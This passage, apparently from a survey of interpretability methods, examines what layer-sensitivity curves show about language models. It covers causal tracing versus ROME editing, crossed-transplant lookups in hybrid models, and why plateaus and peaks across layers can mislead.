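If a peak shows where a fact is stored, it should help predict where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gets right. They traced each fact separately, using windows of five MLP layers, and then edited it at each of nine layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

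Researchers usually apply ROME and its successor MEMIT within layers 4–9 of GPT-J. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside that range, for example at layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still edit them. Its average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

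Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

That comparison exaggerates the failure somewhat. ROME worked almost everywhere, so once the layer was known, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The same study also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It contributed most clearly in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer about a subject hidden by noise.

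The sharpness of the peak didn't help either. When Hase and colleagues kept only the facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the results were nearly the same.

#### Storage and editing as different questions

Hase and colleagues themselves offer one response, that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model runs, while editing shows which weights one can change to make the model give another answer. An edit at layer 6 could add enough support for the new answer to override what layers 16–20 contribute, without changing the weights that store the old fact.

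An edit in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) looks like an override of this sort. The tool shows the leading next words in a model's stream at each layer. In unedited GPT-2 XL, "South" (as in South Africa) became the leading continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" led from layer 24. If the edit had replaced only the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. Causal tracing would have chosen layer 7 for this edit, and editing there gave similar results.

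Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. They find this surprising because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers damages it. Garcia's finding that many layers of GPT-2 Medium can replace each other makes the suggestion a little less surprising, though nobody has shown that such interchangeability explains why edits work at so many layers of GPT-J.

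If this response is right, Hase and colleagues have removed one argument for the proposal that middle MLPs recall facts, but they haven't refuted it. When an edit also succeeds far from the peak, its success at the peak is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. Meng and colleagues' finding about position is better supported, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

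### Rewording a fact

A storage place shouldn't move when someone rewords the question. Benz and colleagues traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL under different wordings.

| Prompt | Layer that tracing selects |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |
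| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |

They present these as exploratory examples and say that firm conclusions would need a larger study. They also note that the selected layers tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Even so, the differences matter for anyone who uses tracing to pick a single layer.

The second and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2, the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states at the subject's tokens are identical in the two clean runs at every layer. If the model retrieves facts about the tower at those positions, it does so at the same layers in both runs. The shift from 16 to 20 must come from how later positions use the information, or from noise in the trace.

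Smearing could account for some of the movement too. If the traces used ten-layer windows like those of Meng and colleagues, the windows centred on 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 would all contain layers 16 and 17. A source in either layer would give a flat top across all five centres, and small random differences could then decide which was highest, as with ties between equally accurate probes. The examples don't show whether this happened or the fact is really spread over the region. In either case, the evidence doesn't support singling out one layer.

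### A lookup with four possible answers

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that require two lookups in the prompt. Given "The ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice and then use her name to find the garden. They call Alice the key. They wanted to know where in the network a usable key appears, and where the model converts it into an answer.

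Seven of the twelve models are hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers. An attention layer can use the states at all earlier tokens, while a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. In a sequential hybrid, only a few layers have attention. Nemotron-H-8B, for example, has 52 layers: 4 use attention, 24 are recurrent, and the rest only process each position separately. In a parallel hybrid, every layer has both attention and recurrence.

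Information about the garden has to reach the last token from an earlier position. This can happen in an attention layer, or in a recurrent layer whose memory has kept the information, but not in a layer that processes positions separately.

#### The crossed transplant

Kale and colleagues copied the stream at the last token of one prompt, the donor, into the same layer of another prompt, the recipient. The copied state could contain the key, a finished answer, or a pointer to the row that held the donor's fact. They arranged the facts so that each possibility would produce a different answer.

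| | Donor prompt | Recipient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Where is the ball? (It belongs to Alice.) | Where is the pen? |
| **Alice** | Office, in row 14 | Garden |
| **Bob** | | Kitchen, in row 14 |
| **Carol** | | Hall |
| **Normal answer** | Office | Bedroom |

If the state contains Alice as a key, the recipient's later layers will look her up in the recipient's own facts and favour the garden. If the state already contains the donor's answer, the recipient will favour the office. If it contains a pointer to row 14, the recipient will favour the kitchen. None of these leads to the hall, so it serves as a baseline for changes that affect every place alike.

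Let Δ be the change in a place's logit when the researchers insert the donor's state. Then

key effect = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

answer effect = Δ(office) − Δ(hall).

Suppose a transplant just before an attention layer raises the garden by 1.5, the office by 0.5 and the hall by 0.4. The key effect is 1.1 and the answer effect is 0.1. If a transplant just after that layer changes the garden by 0.1, the office by 2.9 and the hall by 0.3, the key effect is −0.2 and the answer effect is 2.6. The layer evidently turned the donor's key into the donor's answer. The recipient still had to do the lookup on the earlier state, using its own facts, but the later state already contained the result of the donor's lookup, "office".

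Causal tracing can't distinguish a state that contains the answer from one that contains only the identity of the subject, from which later layers can still find the answer. Restoring either one makes "Seattle" more likely.

#### The 23 profiles

Kale and colleagues ran the transplant at every layer of the twelve models, using 200 sets of prompts for each curve. Each prompt listed 17 facts, about code words and numbers in one task and people and apartment numbers in the other. One model was too inaccurate on the second task to include, which left 23 pairs of curves, or profiles.

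The resolving layer is the layer with the largest rise in the answer effect. In all 23 profiles, the key effect was highest at the input to the resolving layer and fell across it. In Nemotron-H-8B, the resolving layer was layer 40, the last one with attention. The key effect was 1.13 at its input and negative after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has attention in every later layer, the key effect fell by only 24 percent on the first task and 12 percent on the second, because later layers could still use the key.

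The two landmarks come from the same transplants, so some agreement might be automatic. To check, Kale and colleagues identified the band of layers, 3 to 12 layers wide, where most of the answer effect's rise took place. They calculated that a resolving layer picked at random from the attention layers in that band would coincide with the peak of the key effect in 3.1 of the nine model families on average. The actual resolving layer coincided with the peak in all nine.

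Some peaks did not stand out clearly from their neighbours. In Granite-H, another sequential hybrid, the key effect was only 0.01 higher before layer 35 than before layer 33. The peak's height alone is a poor reason to choose layer 35. Better evidence is that the key effect collapses across that layer while the answer effect rises.

The architecture provides a separate check on the location. Nemotron-H-8B's four attention layers accounted for 95 percent of the rise in the answer effect, though 24 recurrent layers could also have contributed. In each of the other sequential hybrids, attention accounted for at least 88 percent of the rise. The designers placed the attention layers before anyone drew these curves, so the agreement doesn't depend on interpreting a peak conveniently afterwards.

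### How many layers share the rise

A peak can look sharp while many other layers contribute a little each. Kale and colleagues measure concentration by first giving each attention layer its share p of the total rise in the answer effect, with layers where the effect falls counting as zero. The effective number of layers is then

exp(−Σ p · log p),

summed over those layers. If n layers have equal shares, the effective number is n.

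Suppose the answer effect rises by 1.4 at one layer and 0.6 at another, and falls by 0.2 at a third. The layers' shares of the total rise are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, since a fall counts as zero. The entropy of these shares, −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), is 0.61, and exp(0.61) is 1.84. Two layers sharing the rise equally would give 2, so the rise here is slightly more concentrated than that.

The effective number doesn't describe the whole shape of the curve. If one layer has a share of 0.65 and seven others have 0.05 each, the effective number is 3.8, nearly the same as for four equal layers. Kale and colleagues also report the largest single share, which distinguishes the two cases.

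| Model | Layers with attention | Resolving layer | Effective number (two tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 4 of 52 | 40 | 1.9, 1.9 |
| Granite-H | 4 of 40 | 35 | 1.8, 2.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 of 38 | 29 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | All | 29 | 3.2, 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 22 | 2.9, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 16 | 7.1, 8.0 |

Over all twelve models, the effective number was 1.7 to 2.0 in the sequential hybrids and 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. The low numbers for hybrids mostly reflect where their designers put attention, so they don't establish that hybrids organize the lookup more locally. Each sequential hybrid had exactly two attention layers in the band where the rise took place, so it could hardly have spread the lookup over more. Relative to the attention they have, the ordinary transformers are more selective, since they use only a small part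 of it.

A low effective number isn't evidence of a stage either, because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the layers. In Nemotron-H-8B, the rise took place mainly at layers 29 and 40, so the lookup has definite locations, but those layers are not contiguous.

### Testing what the layers do

The profiles show where the key becomes an answer. To find out which components do this, Kale and colleagues examined the 32 attention heads in the resolving layer. Using separate examples, they chose the eight heads that mattered most. They then recorded how the transplant changed those heads' outputs and added only these changes to an otherwise normal recipient run. This reproduced almost the whole key effect in Nemotron-H-8B, 69–75 percent of it in Granite-H, and 93–96 percent in Nemotron-3 Nano, a larger hybrid. The chosen heads reproduced more of the effect than any of the random sets of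 eight tested.

Holding every head in the resolving layer at its normal recipient output removed the key's effect in Nemotron-H-8B and Granite-H. In Nano, 36–39 percent of the effect remained, as expected, because Nano has another attention layer (layer 42) that can still use the key.

These results show that the heads are relevant, but the heads could either look up the key or just pass on an answer from elsewhere. To test which, Kale and colleagues inserted the donor's state while fixing the heads' outputs to those from the donor prompt. If the heads only passed on something from the donor, this should have preserved the key effect, but it removed most of the effect. The heads therefore need to work on the recipient's facts, which is good evidence that they perform the lookup.

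Kale and colleagues also tested how the key reaches the attention layer. They took a donor run with Alice as the key and replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a run with Bob as the key. In Nemotron-H-8B, they selected the three recurrent layers that had raised the key effect most. The swap left 10 percent of the lookup for Alice and produced 31 percent of the normal lookup for Bob.

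They repeated this with three recurrent layers that had hardly changed the key effect in the profile. 72 percent of the lookup for Alice remained, but the swap still created 26 percent of the lookup for Bob. The flat stretch of the curve therefore did not show that these layers can supply part of a new key, even though the model hardly relies on them for the old one. In Granite-H, swapping layer 24 alone removed most of the lookup for Alice, and swapping the comparison layers did almost nothing.

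Kale and colleagues also found that recurrent layers, and not only attention layers, can look facts up in some hybrids. In a third task, with people and places, they changed the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer so that it placed Alice in the kitchen instead of the garden. This multiplied the odds of the kitchen against the garden by 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids and had no detectable effect in the other three. Attention's share of the rise in Nemotron-H-8B was also lower on this task, at 86 percent. Attention still does most of the lookup, so locating the lookup there is approximately right for particular models and tasks.

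Kale and colleagues' peak is better evidence for a location than the peak from causal tracing, because their experiment could have contradicted that location in several ways. The transplant could have favoured the kitchen or the office, the rise could have fallen mostly on recurrent layers, and the chosen heads could have done no better than random ones. Causal tracing gave researchers only a recovery score, usually for a window of layers, and the main independent test was editing, which succeeds at nearly every layer.

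Part of this advantage disappears in ordinary transformers. The crossed transplant works there too and showed the same relation between the two effects. But every layer has attention, so the architecture doesn't rule out any layer as the place where the lookup happens, and the head and recurrent-output experiments covered only hybrids. In ordinary transformers, the evidence for the location therefore comes mainly from the profile, which in Llama 3.1 8B spreads the conversion over the equivalent of seven or eight layers.

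### From a peak to a name

A peak can also be named after an operation that nobody has tested at that layer. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of a damaged model with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke. Both had to name the objects in 175 pictures. The model, LLaVA 1.6, takes images as well as text and has 40 language layers. The researchers damaged one layer at a time by multiplying its weights by random noise. For each layer, they measured how well the model's success rates on the pictures correlated with the patients'.

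The rank correlation was highest at layer 22, which Yang and colleagues describe as a semantic processing layer, or one that deals with word meanings. In support, they cite probing studies which found that middle and later layers of transformers encode meaning. These include work on BERT, an older text-only model trained to fill in masked words. Such studies may suggest where to look in LLaVA, but they can't show what its layer 22 does. Even in the same model, the layer where a probe works best may not be the one the output depends on most, as Jiang found for nested brackets.

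The maximum itself is less distinct than a single layer number suggests.

| Layer | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank (Spearman) correlation** | 0.435 | 0.493 | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.489 | 0.444 |
| **Linear (Pearson) correlation** | 0.328 | 0.378 | 0.403 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.313 |

The rank correlation varies by only 0.022 from layer 21 to layer 26, and the linear correlation is highest at layer 26. Both measures point to a broad region around the middle of the network, and neither gives much reason to single out layer 22.

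The curve also measures how often the model names each picture correctly, which depends on recognizing the object as well as finding the word. Semantic errors, such as saying "dog" for a cat, would be a more direct measure of how the model handles meaning. Yang and colleagues measured these too and found the best match with patients at layer 35. If layer 22 were where the model processes meaning, one would expect the two curves to agree more closely.

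The amount of damage may also explain the peak. Averaged over noise settings, the model named about 25 percent of the pictures correctly when the noise was in the first few layers, and about 80 percent when it was in the last. Pictures differ most in difficulty when the damage is moderate, because the model fails on nearly all of them when the damage is severe and on very few when it is slight. The correlation with patients could therefore be highest in the middle even if no layer there specialized in meaning, just as a network of identical layers can produce a hump. Yang and colleagues observe that the match peaks where the damage is neither trivial nor catastrophic.

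Four smaller models show no sign of a common semantic depth. Their best matches with the patients came at layer 4 of 32, 13 of 28, 19 of 32 and 22 of 28. This evidence is weak because Yang and colleagues ran each of these models with only one set of random noise and took the best result from many settings.

Their main finding doesn't depend on the name. The model resembled the patients in six of eight categories of response. They attribute the two mismatches to processing the sounds of words, which the model doesn't do. To test whether layer 22 specializes in meaning, one could adjust the noise so that damage to any layer lowered accuracy by the same amount. If it does, damage there should still produce a larger share of semantic errors than damage elsewhere.

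## What a broad plateau shows

A broad plateau is consistent with computation spread across many layers, but at least four other arrangements can produce the same flat stretch. An ordinary sweep can't distinguish between them because it disturbs one layer at a time and averages the results over prompts.

### Five causes

| Cause | What happens | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Small similar steps** | Each layer adds a little to the answer | Each layer's own output has a small effect on every prompt, and deleting more layers does proportionately more damage |
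| **Redundancy** | Any one of several layers can do the whole job | Deleting one layer does almost nothing, but deleting all of them does a lot of damage |
| **Carrying** | An earlier layer wrote the information, and these layers leave it in the stream | Patching the whole stream has a large effect, but patching these layers' own outputs has none |
| **Floor or ceiling** | The outcome measure can't fall or rise any further | Differences between layers appear with a weaker intervention or a measure that has more room |
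| **Averaging** | Each prompt has a narrow peak, but at a different layer | Curves for single prompts have peaks, which recur in a repeat measurement |

Suppose layers 10 to 19 together add 3 to the right answer's logit. If each layer adds 0.3, deleting one lowers the logit by 0.3, deleting five lowers it by 1.5, and deleting all ten lowers it by 3. If any one layer can supply the full 3, deleting up to nine has no effect, and deleting the tenth lowers the logit by 3. A sweep that deletes one layer at a time would show a low plateau in both cases, at 0.3 or at 0, and the two could be hard to tell apart on noisy data. Self-repair gives results between these two cases.

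Carrying is the usual explanation for a high plateau in a whole-stream patching curve. It can also look like redundancy when researchers measure what a layer's state contains. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) trains a detector on the model's states at every layer to tell whether the model answered from memory or from a supplied text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC using a single layer (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.313 at layer 7 to 0.753 at layer 28. Yet leaving any one layer out of the full detector lowered the AUC by at most 0.006. The paper calls this redundant encoding, which fairly describes the states. But the result doesn't show that several layers compute the same thing, because one layer could have written the information and the stream could have carried it to the others.

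Scores near the floor can hide very large differences. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a sequential hybrid with 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers. Removing all the recurrent layers lowered its mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 0.476 to 0.202, and removing 18 layers at random lowered it to 0.199. Both scores are close to what guessing would give. Perplexity still differed widely, rising to about 268,000 without the recurrent layers and to an average of 1.75 million with random removal. The ceiling on probe accuracy that Jiang found for nested brackets causes the same problem at the top of the scale.

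### Averaging over inputs

Suppose a researcher runs a sweep on 100 prompts, and each prompt's curve is 1 at a single layer and 0 at every other layer. The peaks are spread evenly over layers 10 to 19, so ten prompts peak at each layer. The average at each of these layers is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0)/100 = 0.1. The average curve therefore has a plateau of height 0.1, although no individual prompt's curve has a plateau.

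A network where all ten layers contribute 0.1 on every prompt gives exactly the same average.

| | One peak per prompt | Ten equal steps per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve, layers 10–19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest point on a single prompt | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation across prompts at each layer | 0.3 | 0 |
| Effective number of layers, single prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Effective number of layers, average curve | 10 | 10 |

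Kale and colleagues measured concentration by the effective number of layers. Computing it from the average curve gives 10 in both networks, so a researcher has to compute it for each prompt and then average the results.

Single-prompt curves are noisy, however, and even a flat curve with noise has a highest point. To guard against mistaking noise for a peak, a researcher can measure each prompt twice, for example with two different corrupted versions. The researcher finds the layer where the first curve peaks, then records the second curve's height at that layer. In the example, real peaks would still have a height of 1, while accidental ones would fall back to about 0.1. Without a check like this on single inputs, an average plateau isn't evidence that computation is spread across layers.

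Real networks use different depths for different inputs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a map for each layer that translates its state into a next-token prediction. On average, the predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer, but the model settled on an answer later for examples that take longer to learn in training. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that when the answer to a factual question has several tokens, the first token needs more layers than the rest. A smooth average could therefore combine sudden changes at different depths, rather than reflect many small steps. In highway networks, an older design where gates control how much each layer changes its input, most gates are closed on any one input. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in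 *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out that the average over inputs doesn't show this.

The best check on single inputs so far favours small steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M rotates the residual stream for each token. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the middle layers all made similarly small rotations. The other 0.4 percent hardly changed in the middle layers, and those the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents. The first and last layers rotated the stream by nearly a right angle.

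This rules out averaging as the explanation for that plateau, but an angle measures how much a layer changes the state, not how much that change affects the output. A token's state could turn by the same angle at every layer even if only one layer determined the answer. A layer sweep that measures the output, plotted separately for each prompt, would test that.

Averages over repeated trials can mislead in the same way. When Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity rose to an average of 41,154 over five trials. Removing the six attention layers raised it only to 625. They suggest that targeted removal can do less damage, but warn that the random trials varied widely. One random trial removed layer 0 and reached a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Removing the attention layers also leaves layer 0 in place, yet it did more damage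 than those four trials did on average.

### The plateau in language models

The standard example of a low plateau comes from experiments by Lad and colleagues in 2024. They deleted one layer or swapped it with the next in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia. For each change, they recorded the KL divergence from the normal output and how often the most likely next token stayed the same. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95 percent of their original accuracy on the most likely token. This range evidently excludes the first layer, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model.

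Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, so a layer that runs in the wrong place still contributes something. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models but did little harm in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages. In a later version, they extended the analysis to Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

| Stage | Proposed operation | Signatures |
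|---|---|---|
| **Detokenization** | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion and swapping; attention to nearby tokens |
| **Feature engineering** | Builds features of meaning from the context | More accurate probes and larger patching effects, but little progress on the next token |
| **Prediction ensembling** | Turns the features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear; the predictions begin to narrow |
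| **Residual sharpening** | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens appear; the predictions narrow further and MLP outputs grow |

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. A probe for whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences worked best in the middle layers. The logit-lens predictions there were still very uncertain, so the model apparently represents a word's meaning before it forms a next-token prediction. Token-promoting neurons appeared around the midpoint and were densest at about 85 percent of the depth. To test sharpening, the researchers ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block increased confidence in the final predictions more when the block was in the second half of the model.

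### How robustness and stages fit together

One study concludes both that most layers are dispensable and that the layers form ordered stages. These conclusions are compatible because deleting a layer shows whether the model needs that one layer, whereas a stage may contain several layers doing similar work. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and so 47 pairs of neighbours, and only three of those pairs cross a boundary between the four proposed stages. Nearly every swap in the experiment therefore exchanged two layers of the same proposed stage.

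The deletion curve by itself supports at most three regions: a sensitive start, a robust middle and a somewhat sensitive end. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies inside the plateau, and the evidence for it comes from probes, the logit lens and neuron counts. These show that the contents of the residual stream change with depth, but not that the layers on each side of the boundary depend mostly on others on the same side, as a stage requires.

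#### Ensembles and iterative refinement

The same puzzle appeared earlier in image models. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from VGG, a network without residual connections, and accuracy fell to chance each time. Deleting one block from a 110-layer residual network had almost no effect, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where accuracy fell modestly.

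Their explanation starts from the residual sum, which lets information pass through each block or go around it. A network of n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting a block removes half of them. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. Deleting ten of the residual network's 54 blocks left 2⁴⁴ paths, about one in a thousand, and the error rate was around 0.2. Error also rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks, as expected if the network averaged the outputs of many shallower networks.

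The comparison with an ensemble is only approximate. In an ordinary ensemble, each member computes its answer separately, but here the third block receives the sum of everything before it. Unless that block is linear, its output can't be divided into one part per path.

Greff and colleagues explained the robustness differently. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks refine it without changing what the features represent. If A is the value a feature is heading towards and a(k) is its value after block k, then averaged over inputs

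E[a(k) − A] = 0.

Each block's estimate may be wrong on a particular image, but the estimates are right on average. In a 50-layer network, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth stage tended to underestimate.

This account explains how a plateau can be a stage. Deleting one refining block leaves a slightly worse estimate that the next block can still use. Deleting a block should do more damage at the boundaries between stages, where a block has to produce a new kind of feature, and Veit and colleagues found their small peaks there. But the designers of those image models had marked the boundaries by changing the size of the representation. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so nobody knows in advance where its boundaries are or whether it has any.

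#### Do the middle layers do the same thing?

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered how the middle layers of Llama 2 7B were run, without retraining the model. Running the layers in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel with their outputs averaged did less harm than skipping them. The harm from skipping is evidence that these layers do more than carry information forward, since skipping layers that did nothing would cause no loss. Replacing them with copies of the central layer did the most harm and quickly reduced performance to chance.

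Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. The failure of copies of one layer is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the copies also repeat that layer's errors. Suppose ten layers each add the same useful signal of 1 and an unrelated error of size 1. The signals add up to 10, but the errors partly cancel and total about 3.2 (√10). With ten copies of one layer, the signal is still 10, but the errors are identical and also add up to 10. The copies would fail even though all ten original layers did the same job on average.

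Liu and colleagues argue that most layers of language models work by what they call ensemble averaging. The error in an average of n independent estimates has a variance proportional to 1/n, so the part of a model's loss that depends on depth should halve when the number of layers doubles. They fitted published results for about 200 Chinchilla models and found that this part of the loss was proportional to depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the predicted power of −1. Layers that followed a smooth path in finer and finer steps could also produce a power law, but neighbouring layers' updates were only weakly related in direction, which doesn't fit a smooth path. Whether layers count as similar also depends on the intervention, as Garcia found with replacement and interchange.

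### How many stages later work finds

Later studies agree more on the difference between the ends of the stack and the middle than on the number of stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a three-stage revision by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, which includes a stage that mixes information between tokens and one that compresses the stream. The looped models in that study, which run the same layers repeatedly, didn't consistently show the compression. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also proposes three stages, but defines them as concept formation, reasoning with those concepts, and conversion of the result into text.

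*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) also proposes four stages, though different ones. It places the boundaries for arithmetic word problems at the layers where probes gain or lose particular information. In Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, probe accuracy for the entities in the problem falls to chance at one boundary, and information about the numbers becomes detectable at another. The order is the same in all three models, which is good evidence that the changes are real. But each is a change in what a probe can find, and a different task might put the boundaries elsewhere.

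The block-skipping experiments in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* found boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B, but none near the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues put the start of prediction ensembling. Running layers 18–22 twice improved accuracy on a multiple-choice test, which fits the idea that these layers refine a shared representation. Skipping layers near the end did little harm, whereas Lad and colleagues found the last layers sensitive. The outcome measures may explain this difference, since multiple-choice accuracy is cruder than the KL divergence Lad and colleagues used.

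### Effective depth

If neighbouring layers leave the stream in nearly the same state, one might conclude that the model wastes most of its depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, explain why this doesn't follow. They compare each pair of layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. For a model with L layers, their formula for effective depth simplifies to

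D = L² / (L + 2S),

where S is the sum of the similarities over all pairs of layers. If every pair scores 0, D equals L. If every pair scores 1, D equals 1.

Now suppose every layer adds something completely new, in the sense that the updates have the same size and are unrelated to each other. The states are still similar because each contains everything that came before. The similarity between layer i and a later layer j comes to i/j. With three layers, the three pairs score 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, so S is 1.5 and D is 9/6, or 1.5. In general

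D = 2L / (L + 1),

which is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number. A very low effective depth is therefore normal even when no layer repeats another's work.

Fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fell below this reference value, by 20 to 44 percent. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once they corrected for unusually large states at the first token. Adjusting the reference for the actual sizes of the updates didn't remove the gap, but adjusting for the similarity between updates more than accounted for it. They conclude that the gap reflects correlated updates and is not evidence of unused depth.

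Results from untrained models support this caution. OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, has an effective depth of about 1.2, and so does the same architecture with random weights. The untrained network hasn't learned any way of using its layers, so the low value must come mostly from the way residual connections add up.

"Correlated" also has a special meaning here, because CKA would give a score of 1 to two layers whose updates were exact opposites on every input. The result is therefore compatible with Patrawala and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other. Because Gahtan and colleagues averaged the states over each passage before comparing layers, their measure can't show whether single tokens change sharply at particular depths.

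*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) tried to save computation on the plateau by training models with a gate that could bypass a block of middle layers for easy tokens. At the small scales tested, these models performed no better than ordinary models with fewer layers for the same amount of computation. The paper suggests that larger models might benefit more.

### Different architectures and tasks

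Plateaus also appear in models that don't process language. Tabular foundation models take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six of them on 49 classification datasets. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late one did little. The distance between the states of different classes grew gradually with depth, which suggests that the layers contribute incrementally.

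Separate decoders trained for each layer showed what happened after a layer was skipped. Performance often dropped just after the missing layer and recovered further on, so part of this plateau came from later layers with overlapping functions. Swapping layers did more harm here than in language models, so a low deletion curve doesn't imply that layer order is unimportant.

The extent of the plateau depended on the model's design. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the table more thoroughly before the first of these layers, were less affected by the loss of early layers. Rezaei Balef and colleagues adapt the four stages to tabular models but say that the stages overlap. The third stage was clear in only two of the six models.

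They also trained a small model that runs a single layer six times. It performed almost as well as a six-layer version, while one layer run once did much worse. This is good evidence that repeated refinement can solve the task. It doesn't show that the six separate layers had learned the same function, because the repeated layer was trained to work on its own output, whereas the copies in Llama 2 were not.

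Hybrid language models give less even curves. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Borobia and colleagues found that skipping attention layer 15 reduced accuracy most, followed by recurrent layer 0. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel hybrid with 36 blocks, the effects were more evenly spread than in Qwen, although the first recurrent component stood out. Some of this difference comes from the interventions, because skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its MLP, while the Falcon experiment removed only one of two parallel parts and left the MLP in place.

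The effect of removing components depended on the task, even within a single model. Removing the recurrent components from the last third of Falcon's blocks lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 0.568 to 0.538. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.400 to 0.160. The GSM8K scores come from only 50 to 100 problems, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise. Sun and colleagues also found that performance fell most on mathematical problems when they ran Llama 2's middle layers in parallel. Layers that seem interchangeable on one benchmark may therefore need to run in sequence on another.

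## What two peaks or two crossing curves show

A layer-sensitivity curve with two peaks may mean that the model does one thing at the first peak and something else at the second, but several other arrangements produce the same shape. Two curves from the same network can rule out more of these arrangements than one curve can, although crossing curves also have more than one possible explanation.

### Five ways to get two peaks

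- **Two operations.** An earlier layer might look up a fact and a later one put it into words. If so, some change to the prompt should alter the first peak but not the second, and some other change should do the reverse.
- **One operation done twice.** Both peaks should respond to the same changes. The lookup that Kale and colleagues traced mainly to layers 29 and 40 of Nemotron-H-8B may be an example.
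- **Two kinds of prompt.** If some prompts peak at layer 8 and the rest at layer 20, the average curve has both peaks, but curves for single prompts have one each.
- **Special first and last layers.** The two ends of the stack are often unlike the rest, as in GPT-2 Medium, and damage to them can harm almost everything the model does. Peaks of this sort should appear at the same layers on unrelated tasks.
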